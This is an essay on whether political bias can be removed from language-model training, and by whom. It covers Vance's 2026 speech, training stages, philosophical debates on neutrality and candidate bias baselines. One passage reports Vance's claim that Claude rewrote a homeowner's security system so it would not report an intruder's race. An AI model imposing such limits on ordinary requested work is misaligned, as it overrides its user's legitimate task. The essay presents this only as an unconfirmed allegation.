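# Removing political and value bias from AI training data: whether it can be done, and who should decide

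## The dispute, and how political values get into a language model

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Elon Musk's Grok all run on them. People ask these chatbots to explain a tax bill, sum up a candidate's record or draft a letter to a senator, so a slant in the answers could reach many voters. Some politicians and governments therefore want developers to remove political bias from the models, often by cleaning the text the models learn from. Critics reply that choosing this text always involves value judgments.

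US Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of bias on 1 December 2026, in a speech at Samford University, a private Christian university in Alabama. The speech responded to the Republican defeat in the midterm elections a month earlier (PBS News, *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses*, 2026). *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (webindia123, 2026) reports his remarks on AI at length. Vance said that the creators of virtually every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He warned that if the public cannot hold these developers to account, they will "embed their worldview into every search, every chat" and filter what people get to see. He called this a threat to free speech, a point highlighted in Zimmermann's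 Washington Examiner article, *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (2026).

As an example, Vance said that Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. webindia123 reports this as Vance's claim and includes no account from the homeowner or Anthropic. Vance had already said at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI "must remain free from ideological bias", according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

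The opposing argument was also in print before the speech. Humphreys (2025), in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, called AI without ideology "a fantasy", arguing that people cannot organise information without imposing a view of the world on it. A commentary at Tech Policy Press likewise argued that "Data for AI was never collected or interpreted objectively". Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, answered Vance directly in the New Republic with the narrower complaint that the one developer Vance was ready to exempt is the one who has been caught pushing his politics into a model's answers.

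### Three questions in one quarrel

In much of this dispute, people are addressing different questions: whether the models lean politically, whether it makes sense to speak of removing a lean, and who may set the standard. The speech and the replies shift between these questions, although answering one doesn't settle the other two.

Whether models lean politically has to be measured, and Vance's remarks contain little measurement. They describe the beliefs of the people who build the models, which are at most a reason to expect a lean. A progressive team could still build a model that treats both sides alike. Researchers who audited training text have found more left-leaning than right-leaning material in it, so even a conservative team could build a left-leaning model without meaning to.

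Bias is a departure from a baseline, so measuring it also requires saying which baseline is meant. For example, a model's answers might favour keeping immigration at its present level in a country where most voters want less immigration and most economists want more. The model would then be to the left of public opinion but to the right of expert judgement. If the baseline were equal treatment of both sides, the model would be biased because it favours any particular level.

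Disputes over fact make this harder. In Michigan Public (2025), Okolo, of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, complains that some people count basic scientific facts as left-leaning or "woke". Ringer, another commentator in the same report, says most of the conservative examples he or she had seen were of models refusing to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims. That may well be true of many of the complaints, but it doesn't explain Vance's example. If the security story is true, the homeowner was denied a plain description of a stranger in the house, which has nothing to do with conspiracy theories.

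Supporters of Vance are more confident than their opponents that a political lean can be removed. Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026), a Texas station's report on the speech, quotes Larry Ward, who runs a technology firm, as saying "We absolutely, 100% can corral this". Ward would feed the models a wide variety of sources and viewpoints, but he also blames the programmers, who he says gave AI a "woke" directive. Slanted training data and a slanted directive are separate problems, and fixing one would not fix the other. Humphreys's objection is more basic, because somebody still has to decide which viewpoints to include and how much of each. Some designers accept that objection and aim for pluralism, which means designing AI to reflect several reasonable viewpoints instead of one.

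Vance pressed hardest on the question of authority. He asked of the machines, "who do they answer to?" and, according to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a digest of the press coverage, urged Congress to legislate free-speech protections for the age of superintelligence. The administration had already given part of an answer in a July 2025 executive order. Rozenshtein (2025) explains in *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order* that it demands "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" of any language model the federal government buys. The Brennan Center (2025), a civil-liberties and legal policy institute, objected that the order would promote censorship. Both sides thus appeal to free speech, Vance's against the companies and the Brennan Center's against the state. Others who could decide include panels of experts, a bipartisan body, and the public. To involve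 the public, some reformers propose bridging, which ranks proposals by their support across opposed groups rather than their total support.

People can combine their answers in ways that don't follow party lines. A civil libertarian may agree with Vance that the models lean left and still think no government should correct them. Someone who thinks neutrality is impossible may want the public to have more say, because developers must then choose values and voters have a stake in that choice.

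### From raw text to a base model

Developers build a model in stages, and politics can enter at each of them, often through decisions that nobody made for political reasons. Vance's word "embed" suggests a single deliberate act instead. The Benton Institute's *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* argues that every step in training, tuning and deploying a model forces its creators to choose whose values the system will respect. Immigration is a good test topic because people disagree about the policy, the facts and the vocabulary.

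Developers begin by collecting text into a corpus. Programs copy billions of web pages, and developers add books, scientific papers, computer code and material licensed from publishers. One choice is which publishers to include. Suppose a large newspaper that favours open borders sells the developer a licence, while a rival that favours restricting immigration blocks the copying programs. The corpus then holds thousands of articles from the first paper and only scattered quotations from the second, though the developer may have considered only price and copyright.

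Raw web text is full of advertisements, duplicates and gibberish, so developers next filter it, using a rule or an automatic classifier to drop documents from the corpus. A rule might drop every page that contains a word on a list of slurs. This removes abuse aimed at immigrants, but also pages on which immigrants describe the abuse. To build a classifier, developers give it examples of text they consider good, such as encyclopedia articles, and it scores every other document by how closely that document resembles them. The political choice lies in deciding what counts as good. If the examples are encyclopedia articles, the classifier will tend to score a government report on migration highly and a rancher's angry post about break-ins near the border poorly.

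Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in the corpus. The developer's software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, training seeks the parameters that minimise

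$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it in light of everything before it.

A made-up example shows how this affects political language. Suppose the words "The senator spoke about" occur 1,000 times in a corpus, followed 600 times by "illegal immigrants" and 400 times by "undocumented immigrants". If those words are the only context the model has, the probabilities that minimise the sum are 0.6 and 0.4, the proportions in the text, without anyone specifying which term to prefer. The developer can still change the result by reweighting, which means training the model on some documents more or less often than they occur in the corpus. Developers commonly do this to improve quality, giving reference works extra weight. If the 400 "undocumented" passages are in documents used three times each,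 the counts become 600 and 1,200 and the probabilities become one third and two thirds. "Undocumented immigrants" is then the more likely term, although no document has been removed from the corpus.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with a list of further questions, as web pages often do. It also has no single political voice. Given the opening lines of a press release from an immigrants' rights group, the most likely continuation argues for the group's side, and given the opening of a border-security speech, it argues for the other side. A stance is a consistent position for or against a policy, found in a document or in a model's answers. A single document often has one stance, while a base model mostly contains many, in proportions that depend on the corpus and the prompt, so its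 "lean" can change with the prompt's phrasing.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through example answers, human or AI ratings, and written rules. It uses far less text than pre-training, but it directly affects how the model replies to people.

Training on example answers usually comes first. Developers gather a set of requests and have people, or another model, write good replies to them. The model then trains on these replies much as it did before, by predicting the next token. Asked "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?", one writer might lay out the best case on each side and stop, another might go through the evidence on wages and public budgets and draw a conclusion, and a third might decline to discuss politics. Each approach is defensible, and the model will carry the pattern it learns over to questions the writers never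 answered, such as those about abortion or gun control. Humphreys identifies this copying of human answers as a step at which the trainers' own beliefs get into the model.

Ratings come next. A rater is a person or model that judges which of several answers is better. Developers commonly use these judgements to fit a scoring program, the reward model, which gives each answer a number $r$. In the standard version the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

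$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the question is whether immigration lowers the wages of native workers. Answer A opens with research that finds little effect, and answer B opens with research that finds lower wages among workers who did not finish school. Both describe their research accurately, and 60% of raters prefer A. The formula then scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

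Developers next train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. If this training reached its theoretical optimum, it would multiply the odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a model that started out giving A and B equally often, the final odds would be about 58 to 1. This figure is only an illustration, because real training stops short of the optimum and developers tune $\beta$, but it shows how a modest majority among raters can lead the model to give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. The developer's choice of raters therefore matters, as does whether their instructions cover cases where both answers are accurate and differ only in emphasis.

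Those instructions increasingly come from a behaviour specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. The document can guide the people who write examples and those who rate answers, or a developer can give it to an AI rater that scores answers against it. A typical clause calls for balance on contested political questions and accuracy on settled ones, so the people who draft the specification have to decide how to classify each question. Researchers can study, country by country, whether immigrants commit more crime than natives, but whether to deport everyone who lacks papers also depends on values. Many questions fall between these two. The technologist Sahota raised the same difficulty when asking "What is even politically-driven?" in comments to Michigan Public about the executive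 order.

A specification may instead require even-handedness, which means giving the same quality of help and engagement to requests that mirror each other politically. If one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of halving immigration and another asks for one in favour of doubling it, an even-handed model writes both with equal skill and the same number of caveats. This standard concerns how the model treats its users, so a model could meet it and still favour one side when answering direct questions.

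The last route is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to a model before the user's first message. Changing it doesn't alter the model's parameters, so a developer can rewrite it in an afternoon. A business that builds its own product on the model can usually add instructions too. One line telling the model to treat government statistics as more reliable than press reports, or the reverse, could change many of its answers about immigration. Humphreys cites the reported instructions for Grok, which Musk launched to counter what he saw as liberal bias in rival products. They told the model to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate well.

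Outsiders see only a model's output. The Benton Institute notes that in many cases only a system's makers know which values they tried to embed and how far they succeeded. Suppose Claude did rewrite the security system as Vance described. Its training text may have included many essays against racial profiling by cameras. Raters may have marked down software that sorts people by race, or a written rule may have discouraged it. The model may also have judged, rightly or wrongly, that the camera could not identify race reliably. Cleaning the training text would address the first cause but might not affect the others.

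## Whether "removing bias" is a coherent aim

Many critics think developers can't coherently aim to remove political bias from a model, because no model could be unbiased. They argue, roughly, that training text doesn't determine what a model should learn from it, so developers have to use values to decide. A language model also picks up the attitudes of everyone who wrote its text, and later training only replaces those attitudes with other people's. No political position is neutral, and neither is silence. There is also no earlier, untouched version of the model to go back to. These critics conclude that "unbiased" describes nothing, and that a demand to remove bias is a demand to replace it with someone else's.

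Most of these claims are fairly sound individually. The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because people tend to infer "no model is less biased than any other" from "no model is free of values", and the premises don't support that inference.

### What the data leave open

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives the most general form of the argument in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*. She takes it as obvious that training data carry social patterns, and she sets aside the commercial pressures on engineers. She argues that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could not build a learning program that is free of values.

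Her argument starts from induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Any finite body of evidence fits more than one conclusion, which philosophers call underdetermination. For example, a corpus might contain studies of how immigration affected wages in ten large cities, and a user might ask about a small farming town. The studies are consistent with farming towns responding as cities do, or quite differently. To answer, a model has to generalise one way or the other, so it needs assumptions beyond the evidence, which Johnson calls "canons of inference". Engineers supply them whenever they choose a type of model or a loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training.

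The argument so far involves no political values, and a defender of value-free programs can reply that engineers should rely only on virtues that help in finding the truth. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call such values epistemic because they concern knowledge rather than morals or politics. Johnson makes two arguments against this reply.

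She takes one of them from the philosopher Helen Longino, who denied that anyone can cleanly separate epistemic values from social ones. Where accepted theories have helped to keep women down, even a preference for consistency with those theories helps to preserve the situation. Johnson adds the case of the sleeping pill Ambien. US regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes, because the clinical trials had ignored average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson argues that the original researchers wanted a simple theory, and that in a society that treats men as the standard case, the simple theory was one about men. But a theory that leads to the wrong dose for half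 the patients is bad by the standard of accuracy alone. Nobody needed feminist commitments to object to it, although such commitments may have made it more likely that someone would look.

Johnson's other argument, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Rudner in 1953, is harder to answer. Any inductive conclusion may be wrong, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. An accuracy of 75% is acceptable for a program that detects human shapes to switch on office lights, but in a self-driving car the program should be nearly perfect. Studying the images can't settle where the threshold belongs. A chatbot's developer faces the same problem in deciding whether the model should call an allegation of election fraud false or merely unproven. If the model requires little evidence to say "false", it will sometimes dismiss allegations that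 turn out to be true, while requiring a lot will help baseless ones persist, and voters disagree about which mistake is worse.

A common defence is that scientists should only report a hypothesis's probability, never accept or reject it. Base models don't fit this defence well, even though they only assign probabilities, because these are probabilities that certain words come next rather than that a claim is true. An assistant also has to go further and print an answer. Johnson argues more generally that because people mostly use learning programs to classify and decide, a value-free core wouldn't make the whole program value-free.

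The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a December 2025 preprint, thinks the step from underdetermination to values is "too quick". He grants that values play some causal part in every program, because nobody would have started the project without wanting something, but he finds this trivial. He asks instead what reasons the designers had for a particular choice, and many of those reasons concern getting the right answer. His main example is a 1989 program by Yann LeCun and colleagues that learned to read handwritten zip code digits on mail. LeCun's team designed the network on the assumption that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts. This assumption goes beyond the data, so it plays the role that Johnson assigns to canons of inference. Yet it is only a belief about images, and the team adopted it for accuracy.

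Sterkenburg also answers the appeal to David Hume's problem of induction, which lies behind underdetermination. Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Sterkenburg's answer is that if epistemic reasons can't justify this expectation, social values can't either, because otherwise they would have solved Hume's problem. The lack of an epistemic justification therefore doesn't by itself give social values a role.

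Sterkenburg admits that none of this makes learning programs value-free. LeCun's team also had to choose the network's starting values and a way of measuring error. Accuracy alone did not settle these choices, and the team also considered practical matters such as ease of computation. Sterkenburg also sets aside the selection of training data as a stage where value judgments plainly enter, and that stage probably affects a chatbot's politics more than the design of the learning program does. His objection is still useful because "value-laden" can describe choices made for very different reasons, such as a belief about the world, the amount of computing required or a wish for more immigration. Any of these choices may affect the politics of the model's answers, but only a developer who acts on the wish for more immigration is slanting the model on purpose.

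### A model of human text

Language models may have a problem that a program that reads digits lacks. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024), a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, argues that bias follows from what language models are for. He is writing about harmful social bias, such as racial and gender stereotypes, but most of his reasoning also applies to left-right political bias.

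Pretraining aims to match the probabilities of human text as closely as possible. Anything that shapes the text, including prejudice, helps predict it, so a good model will capture it. Resnik gives the example of the word "nurse". A nurse is by definition a healthcare worker. A nurse is also likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to rely on. A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion too, but it would be wrong for a party guest to assume for that reason that the woman in a dress is the nurse and the man in a suit is not. In the training text, all three are patterns of words that occur together, and nothing marks the last as unacceptable to rely on.

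The words that appear near a political term can reflect its definition, a factual claim or an opinion. A tariff is a tax on imports by definition. Whether tariffs protect jobs is a question for research, and whether they are patriotic is a matter of opinion. A corpus might pair "tariff" with "jobs" and "patriotic" about as often as with "imports", and training to predict the next word rewards the model for learning all three pairings.

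Resnik doubts that post-training can get around this. It replaces the biases of a vast number of writers with those of far fewer raters, whom the developers select and instruct and whose biases nobody understands much better. Developers also have to keep the model close to its pretrained state, since otherwise it can drift into gibberish that happens to earn high scores. Resnik also argues that a correction may hide a bias or shift it elsewhere instead of removing it. He cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models with anti-bias training described African Americans in flattering terms when asked about them directly, yet still showed prejudice against African American dialect.

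The balloon comparison is too strong. Squeezing a balloon doesn't change the amount of air in it, but Resnik gives no reason to think that the amount of bias is fixed in the same way. Hofmann and colleagues found that correction worked on direct questions and failed on indirect ones, which is a good reason to test a corrected model in several ways. Resnik writes that there is "certainly progress", and he concedes that he has no proof that models cannot learn the distinctions he cares about. One of his stated assumptions is that developers pretrain on a huge and essentially unsystematic sample of text, and he allows that selected materials might produce less bias. That is a large concession here, since many politicians are asking for the materials to be selected. He thinks that present methods can't fully remove bias and that developers should redesign the models, which makes sense only if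 removing bias is a coherent aim.

### Whether there is a neutral position

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that political neutrality, by which they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, is impossible even in theory.

The midpoint between left and right, which people who want neutrality often have in mind, is itself a political position. Keeping immigration at its present level, for instance, is a policy with supporters and opponents. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), cited by Fisher and colleagues, makes a related argument with simple arithmetic. If one citizen wants −4 units of some public good and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is 5 away from each of them. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, that policy favours the third citizen, and no other number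 is equally far from all three. With millions of citizens, an equidistant policy almost never exists.

Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by going to an absurd extreme such as 1,000, where the three distances are 1,004, 999 and 994. These are nearly equal in proportion, although nobody wants 1,000. But the gap between the best-served and the worst-served citizen is 10 when the state provides 1,000 and only 5 when it provides 1, so by that measure the extreme is less equal. The example is therefore a reason not to define neutrality as equal distance, and other definitions may do better. Unlike Iwasa's state, a model can also describe all three positions without adopting any. It still has to describe some positions and not others, and in some order, so this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

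Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Iwasa retells a story that the philosopher Joseph Raz took from Alan Montefiore, in which two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win, and the younger one will think this an odd form of neutrality. Likewise, a chatbot that refuses to discuss a ballot measure helps the campaign with more money for advertising.

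But the father has treated both children alike. According to Iwasa, Raz used the story to show that neutrality differs from fairness, so a neutral father can be unfair. Someone who judges by who wins the quarrel will see his inaction as partial, while someone who judges by how he treats each child will see it as impartial. Iwasa quotes a more general argument from Raz's book that any verdict on someone's neutrality depends on the baseline chosen, and that reason gives no grounds for preferring one baseline to another. The first claim is easy to accept, but it is much harder to believe that nobody ever has grounds for a preference. A student who wants help with a debate speech has good reason to care about equal treatment, and a voter who wants to know when the polls close has good reason to care about accuracy.

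Fisher and colleagues point out that neutrality also rests on values, such as tolerance and civility. Iwasa agrees that no justification of neutral politics is itself neutral. That seems right, so a committed theocrat may have no reason to want an even-handed chatbot. But the chatbot can still be even-handed, because people can adopt a rule for partisan reasons and apply it the same way to everyone.

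Fisher and colleagues also doubt that anyone could check whether neutrality had succeeded, because nobody can fully know what a decision-maker intended or trace all the consequences of a decision. With a chatbot, though, people can inspect the answers. Raz distinguished "principled" neutrality, in which someone acts because the action affects both sides equally, from "by-product" neutrality, in which the effects are equal whatever the person's reasons. A school district that buys a chatbot may be content with something like the by-product kind. It can compare what the model writes for each side without knowing anyone's intentions. How the answers affect elections will remain uncertain, as it does with newspapers.

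On the technical side, Fisher and colleagues point to slanted data, slanted raters and chance. Because a model picks its words partly at random, it could be neutral on average and still lean in a particular answer. For example, a model might open with the case for more immigration half the time and with the case for less the other half. Each answer puts one side first, so the model would fail a neutrality standard applied to single answers but pass one applied to all its answers together.

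Despite their title, Fisher and colleagues want developers to approximate neutrality, and they propose eight ways of doing so. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", but Iwasa reads the same book, *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), as showing that a state can "neither achieve nor even approximate" neutrality. The two readings are compatible if approximation requires a fixed baseline. Once someone has fixed what counts as help, a country that ships ten rifles to one army departs less from equal help than a country that ships ten thousand. Without a fixed baseline, "less" has no clear meaning, because a change that brings the country nearer to one standard may take it further from another. Iwasa is also concerned with a state's neutrality among all conceptions of a good life, which is a far more ambitious aim than treating requests about tax policy alike. Wojciech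 Sadurski, whom Iwasa criticises, had argued against Raz that people can be neutral in a specific dispute without being neutral about the whole of life.

### No untouched version to restore

Talk of removing bias suggests that there is an unbiased version underneath. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American digital-rights groups, opposed it mainly on free-speech grounds. They also argued that there is no "unaltered" baseline for developers to return to.

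The groups point out that even the base model, the natural candidate for an unaltered original, represents patterns in one limited collection of text. They also note that "accuracy" in the strict technical sense means only how well the model matches those patterns, so a model that perfectly matched a corpus full of errors would count as perfectly accurate. Developers also cannot turn a base model into an assistant without deciding which answers are better. The groups conclude that no stage of a model's life cycle is purely factual or mechanical.

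They are right. A developer can't strip off a "woke" layer to find the true model beneath it, because earlier choices about which text to use shaped that model too. But a developer can keep a copy of a model before changing it and put the same questions to both versions. If a new line in the system prompt makes the model praise one party's candidates twice as often, the comparison shows which party the change favors and by how much, even though the earlier version wasn't neutral either.

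Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also call accuracy an incoherent standard for a language model's behaviour as a whole, though they allow that individual facts in its output may be accurate or not. That seems too strong, because a reader can count an encyclopedia's errors per hundred articles and compare the result with a rival's, even though the encyclopedia as a whole isn't accurate in the way that a single date is. Counting errors won't settle which true facts the encyclopedia should include, however, and many political complaints are about that.

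### Why unavoidable values don't make all models equal

The critics have given reasons to think that every model anyone is likely to build departs from some baseline. To show that all models are equally biased, they would need to show that every model departs from that baseline by the same amount, and they can't do that by arguing only that every model contains values.

Maps are a good comparison because a flat map of the globe provably cannot preserve both areas and angles. Mercator's map preserves angles but makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is about fourteen times larger. An equal-area map corrects the sizes but distorts shapes. Some maps are still more distorted than others, and a cartographer who enlarged Greenland further to please the Danish government would be adding distortion that could have been avoided.

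Standards of bias can also be proved to conflict. Johnson discusses COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of it and found that it wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Computer scientists then showed that three attractive standards of fairness can't all hold at once: equal accuracy for both groups, equal rates of false alarms and equal rates of misses.

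An invented example shows the conflict. In group A, 60 people out of 100 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 out of 100. The program flags 60 people in A and 20 in B. In both groups, three quarters of the people it flags go on to reoffend, and it misses a quarter of the reoffenders. Yet it wrongly flags 15 of the 40 people in group A who would not reoffend, or 37.5%, and only 5 of the 80 in group B, or about 6%. As long as the two groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, a programmer who equalises the rate of wrong flags will make the groups unequal on one of the other two measures.

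It may therefore be impossible for a program to be unbiased by every reasonable standard, and political neutrality probably has the same problem as fairness. Each standard can still be used to compare two programs. If one program does worse than another by all three standards, a court can reject it without first deciding which standard matters most. Johnson doesn't treat all value-laden programs as alike. She wants ethical review boards to assess them, modeled on the boards that oversee university research, and these reviews would be pointless if all programs were equally bad.

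The everyday version of this reply compares models to judges and referees. Every referee has sympathies and blind spots, but a league can still tell a referee who gets a few close calls wrong in each direction from one who regularly favours the home side. Resnik resists comparisons with people because, he argues, we have long experience of human bias and know roughly what to look for, but have little idea what to expect inside a language model. That makes partiality in a model harder to detect, but it can still come in degrees. A more serious problem with the comparison is that both teams accept the rules before the match, whereas people in politics often fight over the rules themselves.

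Deliberate slanting also differs from unavoidable imbalance, much as a bribed referee differs from a fallible one. Any corpus a developer uses will contain more of some opinions than of others, but no developer has to write an instruction to favour one party. A rough test for deliberate slanting is whether the developer would have made the same choice if its political effect had been reversed. A company that licenses one newspaper because it is cheap passes if it would have licensed the rival paper at the same price, but a company that drops the rival because of its editorials fails.

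Outsiders will often find this test hard to apply because the motive for a decision can differ from the justification given for it, a point Sterkenburg takes from the philosopher Z. B. Ward. A politician who owns nursing homes votes for better benefits for the elderly because he will profit, but tells the public that the elderly need help. That justification may be sound. A developer could likewise drop a newspaper for its politics and cite its high rate of errors, and the errors may be real. Outsiders can check the errors much more easily than the developer's motive.

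An unintended lean caused by prices and copyright could easily outweigh a clumsy instruction in a system prompt. Whether the slant is deliberate matters more for blame and for the remedy than for the size of the bias. A company can stop giving partisan instructions, but it has to select text, so the most anyone can ask is that it select for reasons it is willing to state. Vance's opponents need this distinction as much as he does, because The New Republic's complaint that Musk pushed his own politics into a model's answers would have no force if every developer did the same thing by choosing data.

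### What a developer can coherently promise

Resnik offers a formal definition of harmful bias, and it is helpful here because the baseline is part of the formula. Let $a$ be the input to a model and $o$ its output. Write $r_f(a)$ for the information in the input that the model actually uses, and $r_n(a)$ for the same information minus anything that it would be wrong to use. Harmful bias is then a matter of how far apart the model's behaviour is in the two cases:

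$$D\big(P(o \mid r_f(a)) \,\|\, P(o \mid r_n(a))\big) = \sum_o P(o \mid r_f(a)) \log \frac{P(o \mid r_f(a))}{P(o \mid r_n(a))}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. (Resnik's printed formula takes its inverse, which would give the worst score to a model that ignored the forbidden information. His description in words fits the version above.)

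Suppose a user mentions going to church and then asks whether immigration lowers wages. Without the remark about church, 50% of the model's answers open with studies that find lower wages; with it, 70% do. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.5)$, or about 0.082. If retraining brings the 70% down to 55%, the divergence falls to about 0.005. The developer has then cut this bias by more than 90% without eliminating it.

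That achievement depends on first deciding that the model should not use the user's religion. Someone who thinks a good assistant should adapt to its audience would let the model use the remark, and by that baseline there was no bias to reduce. The calculation also doesn't establish whether 50% was the right proportion. Judging that requires another baseline, such as the balance of findings among economists who study wages.

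If a government orders a developer to remove political bias and names no baseline, no test could establish whether the developer had complied. Compliance can be tested if the order requires the developer to bring a particular difference in treatment below a particular level. Reducing that difference to zero may well be impossible, for the reasons Resnik gives, and a change that reduces bias by one baseline may increase it by another. The people who issue the order will also have to defend their choice of baseline, which they can't do by measuring the model.

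## Choosing a working definition of "unbiased"

According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), political scientists tend to avoid the term "political bias" because nobody has defined neutrality well. A developer can still use the term if they name the baseline they measure bias against, and they have at least six to choose from.

### Six candidates

Fidelity to the corpus is the easiest definition to use. Pretraining already optimizes for it, and a developer can check it by comparing the model's probabilities with the counts in the text. But if a campaign group puts the same article on 10,000 websites and the developer fails to catch the copies, a model that repeats the group's line counts as unbiased under this definition.

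Matching public opinion has democratic appeal, and pollsters already collect the data. But the public can be wrong about facts, as when most people believe crime is rising while it is falling. Opinion also differs from one public to another. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, gives the example of Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory over which Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought. Language models give different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country it belongs to. The answers can't both be right, even though each may well suit the people who speak that language.

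A model could instead keep an equal distance from the parties, whose positions anyone can look up. The parties could then shift the model's position by changing their own. If one party wants a top tax rate of 30% and the other wants 40%, the midpoint is 35%. If the second party starts demanding 60%, the midpoint rises to 45%, even without new evidence about taxes. A middling score on a political quiz is also hard to interpret. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* asks whether such scores come from varied opinions that average out, consistent centrism or equivocation.

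Even-handedness means treating mirrored requests equally, so the developer doesn't have to decide which side is right. Outsiders can test it by swapping the parties' names in a request. It goes wrong when two requests mirror each other in wording but the facts support only one. Suppose burglaries fell during a governor's term, and one user wants a speech saying they fell while another wants one saying they rose. To make both speeches equally persuasive, the model has to help mislead an audience. But *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes models that abandon the side they were assigned to argue when factual verification goes against it, which would be a failure in debate practice but probably not in journalism.

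Factual accuracy is a good standard for the governor's case and for many questions about politics itself, such as what a party has promised. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of models on German and Dutch party positions, scores faithfulness, impartiality and calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence) separately. Some of its questions come with no evidence, or with two passages that contradict each other about the same party. But as Stray points out, a writer can deceive people using only true statements, by omitting facts or choosing examples selectively. A chatbot would be perfectly accurate, for example, if it answered every question about immigration by describing a real crime committed by an immigrant.

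The last candidate is equal approval by both sides. People who disagree with each other judge the answer, so the developer doesn't have to guess what they would find fair. Hall, a researcher on a study of perceived slant, told Stanford GSB that adjusting models to users' perceptions could make them more broadly trusted. But both sides may approve of something false. For example, voters of all parties might like to hear that the government can balance its budget without raising taxes or cutting pensions.

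### One question, several verdicts

These baselines can differ widely. Suppose a city is about to vote on a charge for driving into the centre, and users ask a chatbot whether the charge would reduce traffic. Of the passages in the corpus that answer the question, 64% answer yes and 36% answer no. The public splits 50/50, and transport researchers split 90/10 in favour of yes. The chatbot answers yes 64% of the time.

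| Baseline | "Yes" answers required | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 64% | Unbiased |
| Public opinion | 50% | 14 points too favourable to "yes" |
| Expert judgement | 90% | 26 points too favourable to "no" |

If the developer retrains the model to answer yes half the time, it will match the public, but its gap with the experts will grow to 40 points. Even matching the corpus is ambiguous, because a model that always gives its single most probable answer would answer yes every time, although more than a third of the passages support no.

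Part of the conflict disappears if the model describes the disagreement instead of taking a side at random. It makes more sense to tell every user that about nine in ten researchers expect the charge to reduce traffic and that the public is evenly divided than to represent the expert minority by telling one user in ten that the charge won't work. The developer still has to decide which fact comes first and how much space each one gets.

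The three percentages don't determine what the other baselines require. If one party predicts that traffic will fall by 20% and the other predicts no change, the midpoint is a fall of 10%, whatever the studies show. Even-handedness would allow any of the three percentages, as long as the model wrote equally good leaflets for both campaigns. To apply equal approval, the developer would have to show people actual answers. None of this settles whether the city *should* introduce the charge, because the researchers' 90% is about traffic, not whether less traffic is worth the cost to low-paid commuters.

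### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, developed the equal-approval idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Wikipedia's editors aim for articles that all the major participants in a dispute can agree represent their views accurately. Stray proposes that a model answering a question on a controversial topic should get as many people as possible on each side to say the answer fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage of each side approving. He calls this "maximum equal approval". People can approve of an answer in this sense and still wish it had left out their opponents' views. Anthropic has a similar aim for Claude. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic*, reports that the company trains Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing political views accurately enough to satisfy the people who hold them.

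Suppose a developer surveys both sides about three answers. Answer A has the approval of 80% of one side and 40% of the other, B has 62% and 60%, and C has 55% and 55%. If the percentages must be exactly equal, the developer must choose C, even though B has higher approval on both sides. A developer who tolerates a gap of a few points would choose B. Some tolerance is sensible because with 1,000 respondents on each side, the sampling error in the gap is about four points, so B's two-point gap may not be real.

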